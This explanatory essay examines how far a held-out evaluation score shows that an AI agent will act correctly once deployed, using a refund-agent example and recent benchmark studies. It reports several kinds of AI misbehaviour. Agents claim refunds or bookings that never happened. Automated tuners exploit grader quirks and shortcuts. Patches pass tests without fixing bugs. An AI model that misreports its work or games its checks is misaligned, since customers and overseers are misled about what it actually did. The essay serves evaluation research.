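# What a passing held-out evaluation does and does not establish about an AI agent

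## What is tested, what is deployed, and what counts as correct

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools. It may search files, query a database, send messages or move money, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies use agents in customer support, software development and office work. Their developers change them often, for example by switching to a newer model, rewording an instruction or adding a tool. To find out whether a change helped, a team usually runs the changed agent on a set of tasks kept out of development (a held-out set), counts the passes, and ships the new version if the count goes up.

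Before release, the team cannot observe whether the agent will act correctly for real users with real tools, so it uses the count as a proxy. Whether the count is a good proxy depends first on what exactly the team tested and what "correctly" means.

### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines the basic terms. A task is one test case with a success criterion, and a trial is one attempt at it. The distinction matters because a model's output varies between runs, so the same agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. A grader, which may be code, a person or a second language model (an LLM judge), decides whether a trial passed. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial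 ends, such as the rows in a database. The agent harness, or scaffold, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that enable a model to act.

Suppose an online shop has built a customer-support agent to handle refunds. Its harness gives the model the shop's refund policy and tools to look up an order, verify a customer's identity, issue a refund, close a ticket and pass a case to a human colleague. Each task is one ticket. In one, a simulated customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the order is in a test database, and the success criterion specifies which refund should exist at the end. After a round of changes, the team runs the agent once on each of 200 held-out tickets. A code grader compares the refund records with those a correct run would leave, and 184 tickets pass, a score of 92%. The team must now decide whether to ship the agent.

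### A score belongs to a model and a harness together

The results in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) are a good reason not to credit the 92% to the model alone. *ShellBench* tested 19 models in up to five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.0% in Pi and 63.0% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra therefore leads by 4.3 points in Pi and trails by 7.6 in Claude Code, so which of the two models is better at these tasks depends on the harness.

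Across the full range of models, the choice of model still matters more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the median gap between the best and worst of the 18 models that ran in every harness was 47.9 points, while the median gap between harnesses for one model was 8.3. Among the five highest-scoring models, which are the relevant ones for a team choosing between leading models, the median gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. Koc and colleagues picked those five by their observed scores and warn against generalizing from the result. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, found a similar median range of 8.6 points for one model across five harnesses, and therefore reports results for each combination of model and harness.

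The effect of a given harness on scores also varies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a software-engineering benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But in ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra got its lowest score in Claude Code.

Some of these gaps may have little to do with harness design. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. It objects that such comparisons rarely check how much a score changes when the same harness is run again. This is a good objection to claims that one harness beats another, but it doesn't reassure a team about to ship, because the code connecting the agent to its tools is part of what the team ships. The 92% describes one combination of model, prompts,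 tools and connecting code. If the team later rewrites the refund policy in the prompt, it has a different agent that nobody has scored.

### What the agent reports and what happened

Anthropic's guide illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end the conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If there is no reservation, the trial failed, and a grader that reads only the closing message will wrongly pass it.

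This happens often. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that checks the final state of a database. In one typical case, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Advani calls this false success and separates it from honest failure, in which the agent admits that it cannot do the job or transfers the customer. False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, or about one run in ten overall. The share was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also inspect and change the state of the system. The labels come from pattern-matching on closing messages, but a hand check of 200 agreed with them 91.5% of the time. At the airline and retail rates, about seven of the refund agent's 16 failed tickets would leave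 a customer waiting for a refund that was never sent.

A false report can also lead an agent to create false data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that declared a travel booking complete without ever verifying it, then created two real calendar events marked "confirmed".

A tool can also carry out an action and then return an error or time out, a problem addressed in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). In the refund case, an agent that retries after such an error will pay the customer twice. Its transcript contains one failed call and one successful one, and it writes its closing message in good faith. Only the payment records show two refunds. The paper proposes checking before any retry whether the action has already taken effect.

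*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that handles refunds for a food-delivery company. In their simulation, they used the executed business state to determine whether a refund had occurred, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

### Deployed correctness, and the score as its proxy

Checking the outcome is still not the whole of what the shop wants. Deployed correctness is the share of real runs in which the agent achieves the wanted result without breaking a constraint. Over N real runs in some stated period, let A = 1 for a run that achieves the wanted result and K = 1 for a run that breaks no constraint. Then

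deployed correctness = (number of runs with A = 1 and K = 1) / N.

Both conditions must hold in the same run. The held-out score, by contrast, is the fraction of trials that the grader passed, here 184/200. The two fractions count different runs and use different standards for success.

The wanted result is what the user asked for, within the limits set by the operator's policy. If a customer demands a refund months after the return window has closed, the agent should clearly refuse, and a run that issues the refund is wrong even though the customer asked for it. The wanted result can also differ from what the test author wrote down. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users phrase fixed web tasks in their own words. Some asked the agent to draft an offer and stop. The agent correctly stopped, but the automatic checker recorded a failure because no offer had been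 sent.

Constraints cover how the agent reaches the outcome. The refund agent must verify identity before it opens an account, leave other customers' records alone, and tell the customer the truth about what it did. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found that the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. In ShellBench, 40,871 attempts met every correctness requirement, but 4,560 of those (11.2%) failed a safety requirement, for instance by disclosing private information. That share may be too high, since human annotators who rechecked a sample upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures the judge had found. According to Advani, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had graded as successes, and it calls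 these runs "corrupt successes".

The refund agent's grader checks only refund records. If hidden breaches were as common there as in ShellBench, about 21 of the 184 passes would contain one, leaving 163 correct tickets, or 82%. The rate may not carry over from personal errands to a shop's tickets, but the size of the drop shows how much the second condition can matter.

The held-out score is a proxy for deployed correctness, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Using a proxy is reasonable because the team has to decide before the agent is deployed, and even afterwards, as Jiang and colleagues note, no automatic check certifies a whole support conversation as correct. But it is a mistake to treat a proxy as a valid measure of the real goal without evidence that it is one. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this proxy displacement and find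 it repeatedly among 28 deployment cases in fields such as healthcare, education and law.

A proxy measure can even improve while failures increase. After a first round of training on past production conversations, Jiang and colleagues' model completed substantially more simulated cases than the untrained base model, but inspection confirmed more failures in its conversations than in the base model's.

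### Capability, reliability and satisfaction

Capability, which is what an agent can do, and reliability, which is how consistently it does it, are often mistaken for deployed correctness. The two differed clearly for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, which gave each agent three attempts at every task. At least one attempt passed on 75.1% of tasks, a single attempt passed 62.5% of the time, and all three passed on 48.8% of tasks. The last figure is an instance of pass^k, the probability that all k independent trials of a task succeed.

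The refund team ran each ticket once, so it cannot know its agent's pass^3. Suppose the agent's true average for a single trial is 92%. If every ticket has the same 8% risk of failure, pass^3 is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 78%. If instead 92% of tickets always pass and the rest always fail, pass^3 is 92%. The single-trial score is the same in both cases, but the shop would need to handle the failures differently. If they all occur on, say, orders paid partly by gift card, the shop can send those orders to a person, but it can't do this if the failures are random.

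Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure of this. For a task with success rate p over repeated trials, they define consistency as (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when the agent always passes or always fails and 0 when it passes half the time. An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so reliability and capability need separate measurements. Their full definition of reliability also includes robustness to rewording and faults, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and how much harm its failures do. Over 24 months of model releases, they found only small gains in reliability despite large gains in accuracy. They add that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it acts alone, as the refund agent, with its 92% success rate, would.

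User satisfaction can be a poor guide to correctness. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service transcripts without knowing the outcomes. The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, but the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of them (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so a satisfactory rating did not help predict success. The raters were reading transcripts of simulated conversations. A real customer would presumably notice eventually that the money had not arrived, but a survey at the end of the chat would come too early to capture this. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with simulated users, who believed that 56% of failed action tasks were done when the agent delivered its answer, but only 27% after seeing what had changed on the site. Satisfaction can also mislead in the other direction, since a customer may rate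 an agent poorly for rightly refusing a request.

### Three inferences behind a decision to ship

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks the reasoning from a benchmark score to deployment into three inferences.

One inference is from score to capability, such as concluding that the agent can handle refund tickets because it passed 92% of them in the test. This inference is unsound when the agent passes by using a shortcut or because of a grader's mistake, or when a faulty tool or answer key causes an agent that could have done the work to fail.

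Another inference is that a capable agent will be useful in real work. Mondal and Bhardwaj define usefulness as the change in what people can achieve because they use the system, so the shop has to compare the agent with whatever handled refunds before it. The inference fails when real customers, requests and tools differ so much from the test that the agent's skill does not carry over.

The remaining inference is that a capable agent will also operate safely. It fails when an agent resolves tickets but also takes harmful or forbidden actions that the score doesn't count, such as issuing refunds of more than double the correct amount, which Kirgis and colleagues list among their examples.

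Usefulness and safe operation both depend on capability, so a mistake about capability undermines both. Either can also fail without the other. For example, an agent that clears the queue in half the time but occasionally opens the wrong customer's account is useful and unsafe. The 92% result is direct evidence only of capability, and only if the 200 tickets represent all the tickets the team has never seen.

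## What holding tasks out guarantees, and how far the numbers reach

The refund team kept its 200 test tickets away from everyone who worked on the agent. If the team had seen those tickets while writing the prompt, it could have added an instruction for each one, and the score would have risen without the agent getting better at handling new tickets. Holding the tickets out prevents this, so the score estimates something specific, though narrower than "how well the agent works".

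### What a held-out score estimates

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, write the quantity as an average within an average. Slightly simplified, it is

true pass rate = E over tasks x from D of ( E over runs r of the agent on x of V(r, x) ),

where E means the expected average, D is the source the tasks come from, and V is the grader's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In words, it is the expected pass rate of this agent, under this grader, on tasks drawn like these.

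Holding tasks out only guards against memorizing them or tuning to them. A grader that misses wrong refunds in development will also miss them in the held-out set. Holding tasks out also doesn't help if the answers have leaked some other way, or if next month's customers ask for different things.

A quirk that runs through the whole pool of tasks will also appear in the held-out tasks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) found one in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 development questions, one option was a statement that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This statement was the right answer all 21 times. An automatic harness-tuning program detected the pattern and added a rule to pick that kind of option. Of the 124 held-out questions, a small model with the tuned harness correctly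 answered all 53 that had such an option and 22 of the other 71 (31%).

The overall held-out score was therefore 60%. This is a sound estimate of the pass rate on questions built like these, and a fresh batch would presumably give about 60% again, but it is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

### The margin of error

Even for the narrow quantity, 92% is only an estimate. With n independent trials and a pass rate p, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the score and the true rate) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 184 passes in 200 trials, it is 1.9 percentage points. Wilson's formula, used here because the simpler one works badly near 100%, gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 95%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. So the refund agent may fail anywhere from about one ticket in 20 to one in 8.

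To decide whether to ship, the team also needs to compare the new version with the old. Suppose the old agent passed 178 of the same 200 tickets, or 89%. The gain of three points then rests on six tickets, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many tickets the new version fixed and how many it broke. If it fixed six and broke none, the evidence is fairly good, since two equally good versions that differed on six tickets would split them this unevenly only about 3% of the time. If it fixed 14 and broke 8, the gain is still three points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. The eight broken tickets would also be worth examining before the team accepts the overall gain.

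Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when nobody changes the agent. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even in the half of the combinations that used a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose its most probable next word, because small rounding differences on the servers still change an occasional word. These changes matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an early difference can lead the agent to another file or command, which affects every later step. If a team runs each version once and sees a rise of two or three points, it might have seen the same rise by running the old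 version twice.

All ten runs used the same tasks, so these gaps leave out the luck of which tasks ended up in the set. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) argues for separating the variance that comes from task difficulty from the variance that comes from the agent's own randomness. The separation is useful for planning. With n tasks and k trials of each, the variance of the average score is

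(B + W/k) / n,

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between trials of one task. Repeating trials shrinks only the W term, while adding new tasks shrinks both. A team with money for 600 runs will therefore estimate its average pass rate more precisely from 600 tickets run once than from 200 tickets run three times.

### What a clean record rules out

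Suppose the shop is most worried about paying a customer twice, and sees no double payments in n independent trials. If the true rate of double payments is f, the chance of seeing none is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so 3/n is the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials. So 300 clean trials still allow a rate close to 1%, which for a shop with 10,000 refunds a month means about 100 double payments. The team would need about 3,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 1,000.

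Kaur shows that the value of a safety test depends on how common the failure is, and disagrees with people who conclude from such figures that these tests are close to worthless. If a system completes 520 trials without failing, the odds that it fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of nearly 14, which is strong evidence against the higher rate. But the odds that it fails 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

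Provoking a rare failure takes fewer trials than waiting for it. In Kaur's made-up example, a test triggers the failure in 90% of trials if the system is bad and in 10% if it is acceptable. One trial without the failure then divides the odds that the system is bad by nine. To test for double payments, the team could make the refund tool time out just after it has paid and see whether the agent pays again. The pass rate on such tickets does not estimate the pass rate on ordinary ones, so the team should keep the two scores separate.

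### Why related tasks count for less

All this arithmetic assumes independent trials, but test sets often break that assumption. For example, a team short of tickets will write several versions of each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that the usual formula then gives error bars that are too narrow. It recommends clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences that accounts for how similar results are within a group.

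For groups of equal size m, the correction amounts to dividing the number of tasks by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 200 refund tickets are 40 situations, each worded in five ways, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the set is worth about 67 independent tickets, and the interval around 92% widens to about 83% to 96%. If the agent always passed or failed all five wordings together, ρ would be 1 and the set would be worth only 40 independent tickets.

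Repeated trials of the same ticket are also correlated. A team could collect 300 trials without a failure by running 30 tickets ten times each. But if failures depend mostly on the kind of ticket, the n in the 3/n rule should be 30, and the agent could still fail on about 10% of tickets.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated trials are worth paying for when the team wants to know how success is spread across tasks. The optimistic counterpart of pass^k is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds. To estimate either, the team runs each task m times, with m at least k, and counts the passes, c. Bjarnason and colleagues give the standard estimates for one task:

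pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. For a ticket that passed four of five trials, there are ten ways to pick three of the five. All ten include a pass, and four consist only of passes, so pass@3 is 100% and pass^3 is 40%.

Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, whose chance of passing three in a row (pass^3) is 0.75³, or 42%. This calculation assumes that the agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds half of the time on the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.5³)/2, or 56%. Its chance of passing at least one of three trials (pass@3) is 94%, compared with 98% for the first agent.

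Pass^3 measures how often an agent handles the same ticket correctly all three times, so it matters to a shop that wants customers with the same problem to get the same treatment. The chance that three customers in a row go away satisfied is a different figure, which is 42% with either agent for three different tickets picked at random. Pass@k suits work where something can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. It doesn't suit refunds, because a shop can't issue the same refund several times and keep the best attempt.

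Real agents fall between the extremes. One coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. So the agent solves some tasks almost always and others almost never, but on many tasks its success depends on chance.

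*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares pass@k before and after a change to the harness. If pass@1 rises but pass@k for large k doesn't change, the new harness has made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. If pass@k for large k also rises, the agent can probably do some tasks it couldn't do before.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability guarantees reliability only if the agent is always right. At any lower accuracy, two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways, as the two 75% agents do. In their tests, which ran every task five times, agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models recovered well from injected tool errors, but several lost accuracy when the researchers only reworded the instructions. The slow overall gain in reliability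 mentioned earlier was moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and working with files.

The size of that trend is uncertain. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, and the overall reliability score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, so other weights could give a steeper trend. Using only five runs per task also inflates an erratic agent's consistency score. An agent that passes each task exactly half the time should score 0 under the consistency formula, but with five runs it will average 0.2.

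### How reuse wears out a held-out set

So far the team has scored one finished agent once. In practice it will try many prompts and tools, score each variant on the same 200 tickets and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose it tries 20 variants, all with a true pass rate of 80%. The standard error of each score is 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will score about 85%, an apparent gain of five points, even though it is no better than the other variants.

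*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) identifies this as the winner's curse, or optimizer's curse, because the best of several noisy estimates is biased upwards. The bias is smaller if the variants tend to pass and fail the same tickets, since their errors then move together. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would score a little under 84%. The bias disappears if the team scores the winner again on fresh tickets, where it would get about 80%.

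Picking the best variant from a fixed list inflates the score less than the usual practice, in which the team looks at each result before deciding what to try next. Information about the held-out tickets then leaks into the agent through the team's decisions. If the team learns only whether the score went up after each of 20 rounds, those yes-or-no answers can lead it to any of about a million different agents, some of which may do well on these 200 tickets by chance. Under standard worst-case bounds, a team that fixes 20 variants in advance can be 95% sure that no score overstates the true rate by more than about 12 points. With 20 rounds of yes-or-no feedback, that limit rises to about 20 points. The actual overstatement will nearly always be much smaller, but the bounds show why the amount of feedback matters as well as the number of attempts.

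A developer who reads the failed held-out tickets and edits the prompt to fix them learns far more than one bit per round. Those tickets are then development tickets, even if they are still labeled held-out. The traditional remedy is to keep three sets: one to learn from, one to choose between versions, and one to score the chosen version at the end.

### Automated harness tuning

The problem is more pressing now that teams hand much of this work to software. In automated harness tuning, a language model (the optimizer) reads an agent's scores and transcripts, edits the agent's prompts, tools or control code, runs the agent again and repeats. The agent's underlying model stays the same. An optimizer can try far more variants than a person can, and it will exploit any regularity that raises the score.

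Trivedy (2026), in *Better Harness*, a guide from the agent-software company LangChain, calls evaluations the training data of harness engineering and warns that automatic tuning tends to overfit. The method labels each task by the behaviour it tests and splits every category into tuning tasks and held-out tasks. The optimizer makes one targeted change at a time, and the system checks whether tasks that used to pass now fail. People then review the edits and often find instructions that fit only the tuning tasks.

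Other systems limit what the optimizer can see. Ursekar and colleagues' test environment shows the optimizer full transcripts for development tasks, only an overall score for validation tasks, and nothing for the final test. The final test data is absent from the optimizer's sandbox, so this restriction holds even if the optimizer ignores instructions. *VERSE* (2026) shows the optimizer which validation tasks its last edit fixed or broke, but never what those tasks contain. It then tests the result on tasks released later than any used in tuning. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch, so that an edit has to work across all of them. It also tests on five benchmarks not used in the first stage of tuning.

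The improvement left after such precautions varies a great deal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average gain on the final test across three models was 0.0 points, with one model gaining 1.2, one staying level and one losing 1.4. With only 34 tasks, each worth almost three points, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest gain, but it would probably have detected a large one. The same researchers saw big improvements on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 unfamiliar video games, where tuning raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. There the agent revised its harness separately for each game while playing it, which is a useful ability but not evidence that a harness tuned on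 some tasks will help with others.

*Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports held-out gains on all three of its benchmarks, using an optimizer that never sees a correct answer. The optimizer picks ten hard and varied tasks from the agent's past work, has the agent attempt each three times, and looks for mistakes in the attempts and disagreements between them. It then drafts three new harnesses and keeps the one whose runs the agent prefers. After one round, the held-out pass rate rose from 59% to 78% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, from 71% to 76% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 29% to 37% on GAIA-2. Since the method uses no scores, the winner's curse can't explain the gains. Some of them may still be specific to the benchmarks. Pan and colleagues note that the new harnesses record quirks of the graders and environments that had caused failures, and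 held-out tasks from the same benchmark share those quirks.

Ding and colleagues tried to measure how much of a gain is of this kind. They scored four versions of each agent: the original harness, the original with as much computation as the tuned one uses, the tuned harness, and the tuned harness with any detected shortcuts disabled. They counted the drop from disabling shortcuts as overfitting and the original's gain from extra computation alone as scaling. The remainder is an upper bound on real improvement. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain on the tuning tasks, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

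These averages depend heavily on the benchmarks. Overfitting accounted for most of the gains on LiveMath and a simulated household, both full of exploitable patterns, but for little or none of the gains on SWE-bench Verified. A team whose tickets all come from a few templates has more reason to worry about overfitting than one whose tickets vary. Ding and colleagues also tested the standard precaution of choosing the harness by its score on separate validation tasks. This improved the final test score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in 6.

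Validation scores tend to overstate an agent's performance. In 115 of 162 runs, Ursekar and colleagues found that the final agent scored lower on the hidden test than the best validation score seen during tuning. They don't attribute this to overfitting alone, because the test tasks may have been harder. Their optimizers did produce real gains on the hidden test, but mostly from weak starting points. On GAIA, tuning closed an average of 31% of the gap to a perfect score for a harness that did not work at all, but only 2% for one that already scored 60%. A team with a mature agent should therefore expect small gains, which are also the hardest to distinguish from noise.

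An agent's overall score can also rise while its performance on some tasks gets worse. In one case in *Evo-Bench* (2026), tuning raised an agent's overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 while its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) examined individual edits by three optimizers and judged 45% to 48% of them harmful. One edit added an instruction for a customer-support agent to skip the greeting and begin with a text-matching tool, and the agent made 14 pointless calls before failing. Of the errors outside the prompt, 94.4% remained in the final harness. These results are a good reason for Trivedy's human review and for reporting scores by category.

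### Matching the hold-out to the claim

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that what a team holds out must match how general it claims its agent to be. If the team claims only that the agent handles tickets like last quarter's, unseen tickets from last quarter are enough. If it claims that the agent will keep handling refunds as products and customers change, the held-out tickets should differ from the development tickets in those ways. An agent for customer service in general must be tested on kinds of task its developers never worked on, such as exchanges or warranty claims, and a general-purpose agent must be tested in entirely new fields. Adding more refund tickets of the same kind would narrow the interval around 92% but would not support any of the broader claims.

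In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimizer tuned a harness on three tasks that involved making computer systems run faster. The gains carried over to other tasks of that kind and to a different model, but there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of research task. A held-out set containing only tasks of the same kind would have correctly shown an improvement on those tasks, but not whether it extended to other kinds.

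Holding out whole kinds of task is a stronger test, but it fails if the optimizer has already learned about them. For the simulated household, a well-known benchmark called ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues held several task types out of tuning, and the tuned agents still scored almost perfectly on the final test. In the most extreme case, the optimizer had replaced the agent with a 503-line program that contained a table of where household objects are usually found and never called the language model. Ding and colleagues suspect that the optimizer, a much stronger model, had learned about ALFWorld in training and wrote that information into the program. A shop's private tickets are less vulnerable to this problem than a public benchmark, provided the optimizer has never seen them.

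## When the grader and the real requirement disagree

The arithmetic so far treats the grader's verdicts as correct. The refund team's grader passed 184 runs and failed 16, but it may have passed some incorrect runs and failed some correct ones.

### False passes and false failures

A run is right, as before, if the agent achieves the wanted result and breaks no constraint. A false pass is a wrong run that the grader passes. For example, if the refund agent pays the correct sum without verifying the customer's identity, the grader still passes the run because it compares only refund records. A false failure occurs when the grader fails a run that was right, such as when the agent properly splits a refund between a gift card and a bank card but the answer key has a single payment.

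Let c be the share of runs that are right, a the probability that the grader passes a wrong run, and b the probability that it fails a right one. Then the expected score is

score = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a.

Suppose 170 of the 200 runs (85%) were right, and the grader failed 4 of them but passed 18 of the 30 wrong runs. It would then have passed 166 + 18 = 184 runs, the same 92% as before, and a reader couldn't tell from that total how many of the passing runs were right.

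The formula does not include the number of tickets, so a larger held-out set would narrow the margin of error around 92% without correcting the grader's mistakes. With 20,000 tickets of the same kind, there would be a hundred times as many false passes and false failures. The 95% interval would run from about 91.6% to 92.4%, and the true figure would still be 85%.

Because the two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions, they can cancel. With 18 of each, the refund agent would score exactly 85%. That average would be right by accident, but 36 individual verdicts would be wrong. A team that used those verdicts to decide which kinds of ticket need a human would make bad decisions.

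A flawed grader can distort a comparison between two versions of an agent even when it grades both. The formula can be rewritten as score = a + c(1 − a − b). If a and b stay fixed, a real gain of 10 points in the example raises the score by less than 4, which is in the right direction but easy to lose in the noise. A change to the agent can also alter a. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent quicker to pay, and six customers whom it used to leave waiting now get their money before the agent has checked who they are. Those six runs were wrong before and are still wrong, but the grader used to fail them and now passes them, so the score rises from 92% to 95% with no improvement in correctness. An LLM judge's error rates can also shift merely because the new version writes differently.

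### Construct validity

In measurement science, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies this idea to agent evaluations and separates several kinds of evidence for construct validity. One is content validity, which means the test covers its whole subject, not just the part that is easy to score. The refund grader has poor content validity because it covers only payments. Another is criterion validity, which means scores agree with some outside standard, such as results in deployment.

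Caban cites a set of airline-booking tasks, 38% of which an agent could pass by doing nothing. The refund test could easily have the same fault. When the right answer to a ticket is to refuse, a correct run leaves the refund records unchanged, and so does an agent that never replies, so a grader that compares records passes both. Running a do-nothing agent through the test set takes very little effort and would expose every such ticket. The team could then add a second check to those tickets, such as whether the customer received a refusal with the correct reason.

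Graders can agree with each other and still miss the real requirement. A code grader gives the same verdict on the same records every time, and two engineers who both compare refund records will nearly always agree, but neither fact is evidence about the missing identity check. Caban points out that raters who judge conversations with unrealistic simulated users are judging a distorted picture, however well they agree. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 didn't even report a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. The sample was hand-picked, so the share may not hold for the field.

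To find out how often a grader is wrong, a team has to compare the grader's results with an independent standard. For software, a natural choice is the judgment of the people who would have to accept and maintain the code.

### Code that passes its tests and fails review

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some of them failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others check that the rest of the software still works. In the real project, a maintainer, who decides which changes enter the code, would also have read the patch first.

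METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in a study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, much as they would at work. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

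The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier and accepted only 68% of them, so maintainers are noisy graders too. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided the AI acceptance rates by it, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance was still on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

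Dividing by 68% assumes that the rejections of human patches were noise and that good AI patches would be wrongly rejected at the same rate. METR tested how much the result depends on how strict the maintainers were by counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower bar, and the gap for the AI patches hardly changed. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so some of that difference may come from one person's taste.

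METR sorted the reasons for rejecting these patches into poor code quality (verbose code, or code that ignores the project's conventions), damage to other parts of the software, and failure to fix the reported problem. The maintainers did not explain the remaining rejections. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models.

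A patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is a false pass, whether the requirement was to fix the bug or to write code the project could merge. If the patch fixes the bug in clumsy code, it is a false pass only under the second requirement. SWE-bench Verified can therefore be a fair test of bug fixing and a poor test of usable contributions. It is a mistake to read a score of 60% as the share of real issues an agent can handle for a developer.

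METR's study is strong evidence that the gap exists but very weak evidence that it is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. If the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the sign reverses.

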